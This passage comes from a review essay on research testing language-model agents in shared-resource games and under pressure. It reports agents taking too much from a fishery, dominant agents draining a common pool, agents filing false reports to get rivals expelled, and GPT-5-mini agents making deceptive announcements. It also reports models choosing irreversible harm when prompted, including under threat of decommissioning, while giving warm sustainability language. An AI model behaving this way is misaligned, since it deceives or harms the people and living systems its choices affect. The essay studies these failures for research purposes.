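GovSim's survival rate mixes the first three, so Piatti and colleagues also gave each model separate quizzes of 150 questions. Some questions were about what would happen to the lake after a given catch, and others were about the sustainable catch. Models with better quiz scores sustained their lakes for longer. That correlation doesn't show which skill mattered, because stronger models tend to do better on every quiz. When the models chose a catch without group discussion, even the best model chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time.

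The researchers blamed poor foresight and tested a remedy based on the moral question "What if everybody does that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent caught 29 tonnes more. But because the sentence stated the amount, it gave agents the answer to the arithmetic as well as a reason to think about others, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It would have been useful to compare this with a version that gave agents only the number.

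Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery version with three runs per model and added newer models. Their GPT-4o-mini agents each took exactly 20 tonnes in the first month, an equal split that collapsed the fish stock. With the extra sentence, the same agents each took the sustainable 10 tonnes every month and reached the full 120 tonnes. GPT-4o-mini's failure therefore looks more like one of arithmetic or foresight than of competitiveness, since an agent trying to outdo the others would probably have ignored the sentence.

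Wording also changed the results, even when the mathematics stayed the same. In one of Curvo and colleagues' versions, housemates had to remove trash before it made the house unlivable. Of the eleven models tested in both versions, eight survived every run of the trash version, but only three survived every run of the fishing version. The researchers suggest that the models may work harder to avoid losses than to make gains, as people often do. A simpler possibility is that some models tend to pick large numbers, which is the cautious choice when removing trash but the greedy one when catching fish.

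### What is the best possible result?

Experiments with much simpler software than language models provide a benchmark for the fishery and show a failure of cooperation almost in isolation from other problems. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) rebuilt GovSim's lake for agents that store their value estimates in a table and choose among eight possible catches. It first calculated the best policy that every agent could follow at once, then compared it with what agents learned over a million simulated months.

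| Five agents | Months survived | Catch per agent (tonnes) | Equality (1 = identical catches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best common policy, calculated directly | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Each learns from its own catch | 1 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Each learns from the group's average, with many random choices | 12 | 2 | 0.84 |
| The same, with few random choices | 12 | 113 | 0.70 |
| Kant-Q, with shared random choices | 12 | 120 | 1.00 |

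The agents that learned from their own catches asked for about 48 tonnes each from a full lake, nearly five times the sustainable amount. They overfished because they shared the lake, not because they were impatient. A sole owner with the same discount factor, 0.9 a month, would still conserve fish that double every month.

Rewarding the agents for the group's average catch saved the lake but caused other problems. Agents that made many random choices during training hardly fished at all afterwards. Those that made fewer came close to the best total catch but divided it unequally, since the reward depended only on the average.

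In Kant-Q, an agent updates its estimates only after months in which all the agents chose the same catch, so it learns what happens if everyone takes 5 tonnes, or 10, or 50. Five agents choosing at random among eight catches would all match only about once in 4,096 months. The researchers therefore gave the agents a shared random sequence, which made their choices match every time. Groups of 5 and of 200 both reached 120 tonnes per agent with the sequence, while a group of five without it survived 5.4 months on average.

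The method works only if the agents are in identical positions and all follow it. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that it neither detects nor punishes an outsider that overfishes. Their figure of 120 tonnes per agent also assumes that fishing continues after month twelve. If the agents knew that fishing would end then, they could empty the lake in the last month and raise their totals to 130 tonnes each.

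Some language models already reach or nearly reach the maximum catch of 120 tonnes per agent in the plain fishery. In Curvo and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-turbo caught 120 tonnes in all three runs, and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 119.4. GPT-4o also sustained the fishery for twelve months in every run, but it caught only 71 tonnes per agent, 41% below the maximum. The three models would rank equally on survival rate alone.

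### Repairing one agent's mistake

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models, putting one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four stronger ones. The results show why an agreement needs to change with the stock. In a typical first month, the GPT-4o-mini agent takes 20 tonnes and the others take 10 each, which leaves 40 tonnes to grow to 80. When the others complain, it promises to keep to 10.

That promise is not enough, because a catch of 10 tonnes each is sustainable only when the lake is full. If all five now take 10 tonnes, 30 remain and grow to 60. The next month's catch leaves only 10, which grow to 20, and the lake runs out in the fourth month. To repair the damage, the group would have to take 6 tonnes each for one month, which would leave 50 of the 80.

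Groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents lasted the whole year in every run, so they must have held back enough to let the stock recover. Groups with four GPT-4-turbo agents collapsed after 3.7 months on average, about when a fixed agreement of 10 tonnes would have failed. GPT-4-turbo had played perfectly with copies of itself, but in those runs the lake was always full and no agent had to recalculate.

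With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek-V3 agents, only one run in three lasted the year. The lake usually collapsed in the first month when there were three or more GPT-4o-mini agents. A company that tests its agents only with one another could therefore miss a failure that occurs when they share a resource with less capable agents.

### Unequal power

GovSim gives every agent the same rights, which few real fisheries do. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, tested eleven models in groups of four agents running the same model, where one agent may have more power than the others. Each group shares a $120 pool for at most twelve rounds, and the pool doubles each round, up to $120. A boss chooses after seeing what the three workers took, but has the same $30 limit as they do. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In another version, only the king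 sees the true size of the pool and can lie about it to the others.

The paper's main table gives results for six of the models. The figures below are the number of runs, out of five, that lasted all twelve rounds.

| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
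| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The good results among equals are not comparable with GovSim's, because Borah's scoring also rewards agents for what stays in the pool. An agent earns one point by taking $3, but leaving it earns every agent 0.75 of a point in the same round, so the immediate gain from taking is only a quarter of a point. In GovSim, fish left in the lake earn nothing until someone catches them. This difference in scoring may be why GPT-4o-mini, which emptied GovSim's lake at once, kept Borah's pool going.

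Comparing the columns is more informative because the model and the growth rule stay the same. GPT-5 sustained the pool in every run as a boss and in none as a king. The main difference in the rules is the $30 limit, so its restraint as a boss evidently depended on that limit. Across all eleven models, the pool collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took a larger share of what was left.

Even the more successful kings did not conserve the pool for its own sake. In the surviving runs that Borah charts, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one. An optimiser would do the same if it had a fixed end date and placed no value on what was left in the pool.

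### Hundreds of agents

A larger group makes restraint less rewarding. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of up to 256 agents that can't communicate and see only how many others held back in the previous round. In its resource game, each agent takes either a modest share or twice as much. A full stock replaces itself if everyone takes the modest share, but is gone in one round if everyone takes double.

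In a group of four, a single agent that doubles its catch lowers the next round's stock by 16%. In a group of 64, the same choice lowers the stock by only 0.8%, so it does much less harm to the agent's own future catch and is harder for the others to notice.

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote hundreds of strategies in words and then turned them into code. Half the instructions asked for selfish strategies and half for ones that favoured the group. For Claude and Gemini, this difference in instructions changed behaviour less in the resource game than in the study's two other games.

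The researchers then simulated 512 users who tend to copy the choices of users with higher earnings. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. The simulation shows what imitation would favour, but it isn't evidence that real users will behave this way. It does suggest that a developer's cooperative model could lose users to a more selfish one.

### Can agents make their own rules?

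Human communities often protect a commons by agreeing on rules. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) lets GovSim agents make laws. In this version, each agent needs 7 tonnes a month, and one that can't cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game for good. After each harvest, the agents may propose laws written as short programs. A checker tests the programs, and the agents vote on them. The laws can limit catches, impose fines, move savings or expel a member.

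Rehm tested eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. Each model played every version five times, for 40 runs per version.

When the lake could hold 100 tonnes, each agent could sustainably take 10 and needed only 7. Yet without laws, only 21 of the 40 runs lasted twelve months with nobody starving. With laws, the number rose to 30. This suggests that laws help, but it is not conclusive, because the difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six such comparisons.

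In the harshest version, the lake's limit falls to 56 tonnes, which reduces the sustainable catch to 28 tonnes, enough for exactly four of the five agents. The group can survive only by drawing on savings or losing a member.

| Harshest version | Runs with no starvation (of 40) |
|---|---|
| No laws | 0 |
| Laws by majority vote | 1 |
| One agent can pass laws alone | 6 |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | 11 |
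| Majority vote, with 100 tonnes in a shared treasury | 11 |

In all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning, the group had expelled members, which Rehm does not count as starvation. With the treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five agents. The monthly gap between need and supply is 7 tonnes, so a reserve of 100 tonnes can cover it for fourteen months, longer than the game lasts. In a real fishery with a permanent shortage, such a reserve would only postpone the problem.

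The agents often drafted laws that would have reduced their number, but seldom passed them. In a separate test, Rehm repeatedly put versions of one law to a vote. It passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent that would have to leave, and 55% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview did not yet show who would be expelled. Letting the voters read the full program did not close this gap. The agents' willingness to vote for an expulsion therefore depended heavily on how the ballot presented it.

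Rules also need enforcement, which agents can misuse too. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), which includes a fishery with 4 to 20 agents, let members report one another for breaking the rules. Agents instructed to win at all costs filed many false reports to get competitors expelled. Enforcement generally worked better when it considered each agent's record over time and penalised repeated false reports more heavily.

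### Do newer or reasoning models do better?

Newer models have not always been better at sustaining a commons. Under a king, GPT-4o from 2024 sustained the pool in every run, while the later GPT-5 never did. Rehm's models were all newer than those in the original GovSim study. Without laws, at least one agent still starved or the fish stock collapsed in almost half of the runs with ample fish. The need for 7 tonnes a month makes Rehm's game harder, so this result does not show that models have become worse.

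The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Of Borah's two models built for step-by-step reasoning, o3 did well among equals, and o4-mini was the worst of the six in the table. Ye and Steinhardt cite Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models were less cooperative in a public goods game. Rehm makes the fairest comparison, testing the same models with extended reasoning on and off. Extended reasoning clearly helped in the hardest game, mainly because agents proposed and passed more expulsions.

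These results are compatible if reasoning mainly improves arithmetic and foresight. An agent that calculates better can find the sustainable catch, but it can also see that it gains by exceeding its share. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly. A direct test would have the same model fish alone and then in a group, with and without reasoning each time. Cost also limits what the recent studies can show. Willis and colleagues used low reasoning effort to save money, and many of the 2026 models tested are their developers' smaller versions.

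### A hundred harvests by one agent

An agent that fishes alone has nobody to cooperate with, which makes its other failures easier to see. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave a single language model a renewable food supply for 100 steps and repeated this ten times per model. If *r* units remain after a harvest, the next stock is

(r + 1)^1.1, up to a limit of 20 units.

With a full stock, the model can take 5 units every step, because the remaining 15 grow back to 20. If it takes 6 every step, the stock slowly shrinks. If it takes everything every step, it gets only 1 unit per step after the first. At least one unit always grows back, so overharvesting here can't permanently collapse the stock.

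Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed the regrowth, while GPT-4o-mini let the stock fill up and then took too little. In one run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, GPT-4o-mini ended by repeating harvests of 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock stayed at its limit. It averaged 3 units per harvest when 5 were available every time.

The most striking failures came in companion tasks with two goals. In one task, the model had to keep two randomly fluctuating quantities close to a target. GPT-4o-mini did this for 41 steps in one run, then began to push one quantity up and finished 227 units above the target. In another run, it finished almost 11,000 units too high. By then, the feedback showed a penalty of about 110,000 points per step, while the largest reward for consumption was 325.

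In a third task, the model divided 10 units per step between two goals, and each additional unit given to the same goal brought less benefit. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku split the units fairly evenly for the first ten steps, then gave all 10 to one goal in each of the remaining 90. A hint in the prompt to keep the goals balanced reduced such failures but did not eliminate them.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose doubt that the models misunderstood the tasks, since both began competently. One of their hypotheses is that a model starts to continue the pattern of its own recent answers, which it can see in the record of the game, instead of responding to the current situation. The length of the game alone doesn't explain the drift, because both models did well at managing a single quantity with a target.

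This evidence covers only two small, older models. The researchers identified the failures largely by reading the logs, reported no overall scores, and chose the published excerpts to illustrate failures. Some runs went well from start to finish. The fishing task produced moderate greed and needless repetition, but not the runaway growth seen in the tasks with two goals.

Games in the group experiments with language models typically last between 12 and 20 rounds, so they would be too short to reveal a drift that begins at the forty-second step. An agent that writes its strategy as code before the game starts, as in Willis and colleagues' study, can't drift in this way, but its code would still fail if the fishery entered a state the agent had not planned for.

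## Do language models' recommendations change under pressure for output?

A manager who asks a language model how much to fish may also mention a quarterly target or an owner who wants results. These remarks don't change how fast the fish breed, so a model that places a consistent weight on future catches should give much the same advice with or without them. Several research groups have tested whether models weigh the future consistently, mostly with questions about money.

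### Measuring patience with money

The standard question offers a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they recorded how often a model chose to wait at each amount and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's *indifference point* is the amount at which it chooses to wait half the time.

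Suppose a model treats $1,000 now and $1,250 in a year as equally valuable. A dollar next year then counts as 1,000/1,250, or 0.80, of a dollar today. Repeating this calculation for each delay gives a discount curve, whose shape is easier to see at long delays. At five years, the amount equivalent to $1,000 now would be about $3,050 if the model discounts at a constant yearly rate, but only $2,250 if it discounts hyperbolically, with a yearly rate that falls as the delay grows.

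The hyperbolic curve closely matched GPT-4o's answers, while a constant discount rate fitted them poorly. It also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models place considerable weight on future value, but the curve's shape alone doesn't show this, because a model that values a dollar next year at 25 cents can also discount hyperbolically. They excluded models without a consistent curve from their main analysis, so the result describes only models that answered coherently.

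### Do the preferences stay the same?

GPT-4o looked much less coherent in another experiment. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between about 20 cents soon and 20 cents later, and asked at which question they would first choose to wait. They then repeated the test with an instruction to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The possible answers correspond to discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the discount factor of a model that fully followed both instructions would differ by 0.33 between them.

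Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that. GPT-4o tended to become less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, while answers from Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o were so scattered that the researchers compare such models to random number generators. The two GPT-4o results may differ because finding a switching point in a list of tiny sums is harder than choosing between two offers.

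The two models that followed instructions also chose sooner rewards when the prompt described a national disaster and later ones when it gave them the role of finance minister. Favoring sooner rewards may be justified in an emergency, but the shift means that a description of the user's situation can change the discount rate behind a model's advice without anyone stating a rate.

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested a more basic kind of consistency. It set four requirements, including that a model which prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Models that answered without step-by-step reasoning often failed these tests, and reasoning models did better.

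The researchers then measured the time preferences of a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. They fitted its choices with

probability of waiting = σ(b₀ + b₁ · delay + b₂ · premium),

where the premium is the extra percentage paid for waiting and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero. For a person who dislikes waiting, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so a longer delay requires a larger premium. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern, as if someone wanted $120 next year in place of $100 today but would accept $110 in two years. The larger Qwen3-8B wanted more for longer delays, as expected, though it discounted short delays only weakly.

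Emotional language in a prompt can also strongly affect a model's choices. When prompted to simulate fear, Qwen3-4B almost entirely stopped choosing gambles, even ones with a much higher average payoff than the safe option.

### Finding the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, looked for the parts of a model that produce these choices. They studied a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without step-by-step reasoning. In one of their methods, *activation patching*, they ran the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copied the output of one internal component from one run into the other, and checked whether the choice changed. If it did, that component affects the choice.

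Four methods pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network. The researchers then shifted the model's preference by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal activity. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Reversing the pattern favoured short-term answers, and applying it more strongly made the text worse.

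A developer could perhaps use this technique to set a model's patience directly, but patience alone doesn't ensure good choices. In one test, the model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, with a deadline for when the money had to be available. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the six-month offer could meet it, but the model still chose the ten-year offer about half the time. Its choice depended largely on which offer was presented first.

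Of the 30 models that took this test, the only ones that gave the right answer at least 95% of the time came from large commercial developers. They included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family. The smaller Claude models reached that score with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. Inconsistency in small models is therefore weak evidence about how the strongest models behave, though a company may well choose a small model because it is cheaper.

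### Why money may not predict fishing advice

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices and found that they discounted the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people. Even at these lower discount rates, the best plan for the example fishery would be to sell the whole stock if fishing costs nothing. The human figure is a hyperbolic k of 0.013 per day. With a k 3 to 8 times lower, a tonne of fish next year is worth only 39 to 63% of a tonne today, which is below the threshold of about 71% at which selling the whole stock becomes the best plan.

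These models' questionnaire scores don't mean that they would recommend such a catch. People score as even less patient, yet many save for retirement. People also tend to discount large sums less than small ones, so a rate measured with small payments doesn't apply to the value of a fishery.

A money question also gives the amount gained by waiting, whereas a fishery adviser has to calculate it from the growth of the fish stock. GPT-4o-mini's main problem in the shared-lake experiments may have been arithmetic, and a choice between two stated sums would not reveal that.

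Money is also easy to save, borrow and replace. Someone who takes $1,000 now instead of $1,100 next year may have a better investment, and risks losing at most $100, whereas a manager who chooses badly may lose the fish for good. A model acting as an adviser should also use the owner's discount rate, regardless of the rate it shows when answering for itself. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested only financial choices and list other subjects as future work.

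### Six levels of pressure

Northen and Wang (2026) directly tested choices about irreversible harm in *Beyond the greenwash*. Each scenario describes an operational decision. At least one option benefits everyone involved, and at least one brings a quick gain but harms people, living systems or the AI system's own future capability. At every pressure level, 22 of the 40 scenarios involve irreversible harm. The model had to commit to an option within 16 tokens (words or pieces of words).

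The researchers compared the original Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, with three versions they had trained further on texts about decisions that benefit people, nature and AI together. The texts included 198 World Bank project evaluations rewritten as stories. The light version received plain training on the texts. For the medium version, the researchers gave extra weight to the words that mattered most for a decision and added stories about repairing harm. For the heavy version, they also used an add-on network with four times the capacity. The original model's developer had already trained it to follow instructions.

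The table shows how many of the 22 irreversible scenarios ended in the harmful choice.

| Pressure in the prompt | Original | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One metric is the only objective | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat to decommission the model | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Instruction to ignore side effects | 14 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Maximal pressure | 17 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
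| Summary score | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.027 | 0.086 |

The original model chose irreversible harm in 0% of scenarios without pressure and 77% under maximal pressure. The rate under maximal pressure fell to 4.5% with light training, 18% with medium training and 32% with heavy training. The summary score is the average rate across the six pressure levels, with the first and last counting half. It ranges from 0 for a model that never chose harm to 1 for a model that always did.

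Training did not make the models refuse everything. All four acted every time in 16 other scenarios where acting was the right choice, for example against crop pests or disease. Each also scored 42 out of 50 on a quiz of general knowledge and reasoning.

The 4.5% figure applies only to almost immediate answers. When Northen and Wang let the models write up to 128 tokens, the light version chose harm in 7 of the 22 scenarios under maximal pressure, the medium version in 11 and the heavy version in 9. The original model chose harm in 20, and in 4 without pressure. The limit cut off about half the answers before the model had stated a choice, and the researchers then had to make it pick an option, so these results don't prove that more reasoning makes the choices worse.

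The light version did best with both kinds of answer, but the evidence against heavy training is limited. The researchers trained each version and ran each test only once. When they ran the medium version with more precise arithmetic, its harmful choices under maximal pressure fell from 4 to 1, matching the light version. They suspect that heavy training makes the model fragile and worse at reasoning, but have not tested this.

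### Stated concern and actual choice

In another test, Northen and Wang told the models to begin every answer with warm language about sustainability but choose what to do based on the near-term business figure. The original model then chose harm in 20 of the 22 scenarios even without other pressure, and its summary score rose from 0.250 to 0.973. The score rose only to 0.068 for the light version, 0.309 for the medium version and 0.595 for the heavy version. A manager therefore can't tell from the tone of a recommendation how much weight it gives to the future.

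The researchers also tested 21 deployed models, including commercial ones whose internals outsiders can't inspect. These models could reason for as long as they needed before giving their choice in a fixed format. Earlier, a tight length limit had made about 95% of two reasoning models' answers unreadable. The limit could also make models look safer, since two models that scored 0.00 with quick answers scored 0.173 and 0.136 when they had room to reason.

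Summary scores for the 21 models ranged from 0.000 to 0.927. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 0.000, and the next five models scored between 0.114 and 0.232. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the procedure and software were different. The researchers acknowledge that a score of zero may mean only that the test was too easy for the model.

Northen and Wang have limited direct evidence for their conclusion that most deployed frontier models express concern for living systems but give in under pressure. They asked each model to rate its concern from 0 to 10 and compared the rating with its choices. The choices contradicted the rating for six models and matched it for five, but the other ten gave no usable rating.

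### How far to trust the pressure test

Small technical changes can affect the scores. When Northen and Wang updated one software library and changed nothing else, the original model's score fell from 0.250 to 0.196. That drop of 0.054 is about two-thirds of the 0.082 difference between the light and heavy versions, so the researchers compare the trained versions only with one another, on the same software. A shift of this size wouldn't remove the much larger gap between the trained versions and the original under maximal pressure.

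Outsiders can download the models and the scoring code but not the scenarios, which the researchers keep private so that developers can't train on them. Readers therefore can't judge whether the "harmful" option was always unreasonable, or check how much of each level's wording carries over to the next.

AI systems wrote the scenarios under human review, and the researchers used Claude models for code, analysis and drafting throughout the project. They acknowledge that the test may favour Claude models, two of which have the best scores. Any such bias doesn't affect the comparison between the original Qwen model and its trained versions.

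A different weakness of that comparison is that the laboratory that built the trained models also designed the test they did well on. Both the training texts and the scenarios favour options that benefit everyone, so the models may have learned to recognise such options without learning to protect a fish stock when protection requires a real sacrifice.

Northen and Wang partly tested this with 64 scenarios in which helping people, nature or AI could harm one of the others. The light version chose the harmful option in 31% of scenarios at the lower pressure levels and 38% under maximal pressure. The heavy version reached 52%. The researchers have not yet worked out which interests the models sacrificed, so it is hard to say how many of these choices were wrong.

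### Is it bias or obedience?

A model that maximises one metric because its operator told it to may simply be obedient, and the results fit this reading quite well. In its quick answers, the original model made no harmful choices without pressure, two when the prompt made one metric the only objective, and three when the prompt threatened to decommission it. The number jumped to 14 when the prompt told it to ignore side effects, the main reason to choose differently. Obedience could also explain its behaviour with the sustainability language, since that prompt told it to decide by the business figure.

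Obedience may not fully explain the harmful choices, because the original model also made them in 4 of 22 scenarios without pressure when it wrote longer answers. Testing the two explanations would require situations in which they predict different choices.

| Test in the example fishery | If the model is obedient | If it favours short-term output |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it to maximise the remaining stock and ignore income | Cuts the catch as readily as it raised it | Still allows more fishing than the instruction implies |
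| Give it the facts but no objective | Balances catch and stock | Recommends heavy fishing |
| Put the order to maximise landings in a message from someone with no authority | Disregards the order | Raises the catch anyway |
| Ask separately which plan is better for the owner over 20 years | Picks the sustainable plan, even if it was told to carry out the other | Picks the heavy-fishing plan |

The money experiment by Mazyaki and colleagues resembles the first test. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini gave patient or impatient answers as instructed, so they seem to have been following orders. Northen and Wang studied decisions about irreversible harm, but they pushed models only towards the short term. It would be easy to add the opposite instruction to their test.

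Overfishing depletes a stock just as much under either explanation, but the remedy differs. If the model has a bias, its developer has to retrain it or the manager has to choose another model. If it is following instructions, the organisation can change them or set a minimum stock that no instruction can override.

Training a model to resist pressure can also cause harm when the pressure is justified. A model trained to protect living stocks might refuse to help the village whose crops have failed. The 16 scenarios in which acting was right don't cover this case, because they concern pests, disease, non-living infrastructure and assets that are already degraded, not a healthy stock that people urgently need.

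### Deception in a sustainability game

Pressure can come from rivals as well as from a manager. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 GPT-5-mini agents compete for up to 40 turns. Each agent controls polluting industry, clean industry and military units, and can attack its neighbours to take their industry. Each turn, every polluting unit uses up one unit of a shared biosphere, and so does every military unit beyond the number of clean industry units. If the biosphere runs out, all the agents lose.

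Each agent starts with 5 polluting, 10 clean and 5 military units. If nobody changed anything, the group would use 100 units of biosphere a turn, or 4,000 over the whole game. Agents that build more industry or weapons to keep up with their neighbours can use up the biosphere much faster.

In most versions of the game, agents could announce whom they would attack next. The researchers count an announcement as deceptive if the agent then does something else. Agents made deceptive announcements even when nobody had told them they could lie. Explicit permission to lie increased bluffing and diversion more than direct backstabbing. Some of these mismatches may not be lies, because an agent can revise its plan when its neighbours' forces change between the announcement and the attack.

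Announcements helped preserve the biosphere, even though some were false. They cut the share of games ending in extinction from 40% to 7%. Agents preserved 26% of the biosphere on average without announcements. When agents made announcements, the share preserved depended on whether they were allowed to lie and could see how truthful their neighbours had been.

| | No record of past truthfulness | Record visible |
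|---|---|---|
| No permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Permission to lie | 46% | 61% |

However, the share of agents that survived to the end fell from 65% without announcements to 35% with them, and attacks rose slightly. Fewer surviving agents means less industry, which may explain part of the benefit to the biosphere. An evaluator who looked only at the shared resource would call the games with announcements a success, even though most agents were eliminated.

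Bhandary and colleagues also deceived the agents by claiming in the prompt that clean energy would rebuild the biosphere, when it could only slow the loss. Every agent received this claim, so the study can't show how much damage the false belief did. But when the researchers added a line to the prompt stating how much of the biosphere was left, the agents depleted it more slowly and made fewer false announcements. Yearly stock surveys could similarly help a fishery adviser working from a wrong growth rate.

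## How can long-term sustainability be written into an objective?

If fishing costs nothing, an owner of the example fishery who discounts at 20% leaves 25,000 tonnes in the water. Suppose the government wants 40,000. A developer can write that target into the owner's software in several ways, all of which produce the same catch if conditions stay as expected. If growth, prices or the owner's discount rate change, some of these methods no longer protect the stock.

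### A bonus or a floor

One way is to reward the software for the fish it leaves behind. Each season's score becomes

score = catch + b · s,

where s is the stock left in the water and b is a bonus, counted in landed tonnes. Leaving one more tonne costs a tonne of catch now. In return, the owner gets b now and 1 + marginal growth tonnes next season, which count for 1/1.2 as much. The best stock is where the two sides are equal:

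1 = b + (1 + marginal growth)/1.2.

With a bonus of 0.10, the marginal growth rate has to be 8%, which the example fishery has when its stock is 40,000 tonnes. The alternative is a *floor*, which rules out any catch that leaves a stock of less than 40,000 tonnes, however much the catch would earn.

The table shows how much stock each method leaves after a change the software knows about. The method in the middle column uses a bonus that rises as fish become scarce. When the stock is s tonnes, the bonus for leaving one more tonne is 4,000/s, which is 0.10 at 40,000 tonnes and 0.20 at 20,000.

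| What changes | Fixed bonus of 0.10 | Bonus that rises with scarcity | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| The growth parameter falls from 0.4 to 0.3 | about 36,700 | about 37,800 | 40,000 |
| The price of fish doubles, but the bonus is a fixed sum of money | 32,500 | about 33,900 | 40,000 |
| The owner's discount rate rises to 40% | 17,500 | about 26,500 | 40,000 |
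| The ground can feed only 40,000 tonnes | 16,000 | about 21,300 | 40,000, with no fishing |

A fixed bonus is weighed against everything else in the objective, so it loses its effect when fishing becomes more attractive. The rising bonus keeps more of its effect. *Mathematical model for sustainable fisheries resource management accounting for size spectrum* (2026) uses a similarly shaped function to value the spawning fish left at the end of a season, and links that shape to risk aversion.

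The floor holds in every row, but in the last row it closes the fishery permanently, even though the smaller ground could still yield 4,000 tonnes a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) draws a similar contrast between taxes and caps on resource use, and argues that caps guarantee sustainability. A cap can guarantee sustainability only if someone sets it at the right level and enforces it.

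Bonuses also require a value for each extra unit of stock, which nobody can measure directly. *Optimal Harvesting under Stochastic Control* (2026) assumes this value is 0.35 · (1 − X), where X is the stock, rather than calculating it from the full model. It also uses the yearly catch as a proxy for the stock. A fleet that overfishes would then appear to have plenty of fish, so the formula would put a low value on conservation when the stock most needs it.

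Developers sometimes write a cap into the objective as a weight, which loses the advantages of a cap. In *NDRL* (2025), software that irrigates and fertilises cotton receives a reward of −5,370 once it has used 537 mm of water or 250 kg of nitrogen per hectare. The penalty is the same whether the software exceeds the water limit by 1 mm or 100 mm. Both limits are the amounts used on the study's control field, so they don't depend on how much water the region can spare.

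### When a floor fails

A floor is only as reliable as the stock estimate. If the manager overestimates the stock by 20% every year, the example fishery settles at about 31,900 tonnes left in the water, while the manager records 40,000. Eisenack, Scheffran and Kropp, in *Viability Analysis of Management Frameworks for Fisheries*, consider an exact stock assessment impossible with the available methods.

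A floor can also rule out a justified catch. When the season opens with 49,600 tonnes, the floor allows a catch of 9,600, even if crops have failed and a tonne of fish is worth twice as much this year as next. An emergency clause could let the village take 24,600 tonnes once and leave 25,000. The fishery would then close for one season and land only 1,275 tonnes in the next, before returning to 9,600. The village would gain 15,000 tonnes now and lose 17,925 later, which is worthwhile when fish is worth twice as much now. The clause must specify who can declare an emergency, since an impatient owner could otherwise declare one every season.

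The right floor is hardest to find when the resource has a *tipping point*, a stock level below which growth suddenly drops. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (To, 2025) calculates the best harvest in that case. If ordinary discounting would take the stock below the tipping point, and fast growth is valuable enough, the best plan is to let the stock fall to exactly that point and keep it there.

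That leaves no margin for error. Suppose growth in the example fishery halves whenever fewer than 30,000 tonnes remain. The fish add 8,400 tonnes a year at 30,000 tonnes, but only about 4,100 at 29,000. If normal growth returns as soon as 30,000 tonnes remain, the fleet loses part of one season's catch. To also studies *hysteresis*, where growth recovers only at a higher stock than the one at which it dropped. If growth recovers only at 45,000 tonnes, the fleet has to stop fishing for three seasons.

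If a stock shows hysteresis and its fast and slow growth rates differ greatly, the most valuable plan may be never to rebuild it. In To's view, hysteresis fits the northern cod, whose modest recovery levelled off after 2016, though one stock can't confirm the model. A manager who suspects a tipping point should set the floor well above it.

### Letting the software adjust the weight

*Constrained reinforcement learning* starts from a limit and lets the software find the weight that enforces it. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard form. The software maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost at or below a limit d. During training, it receives

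reward − λ · cost,

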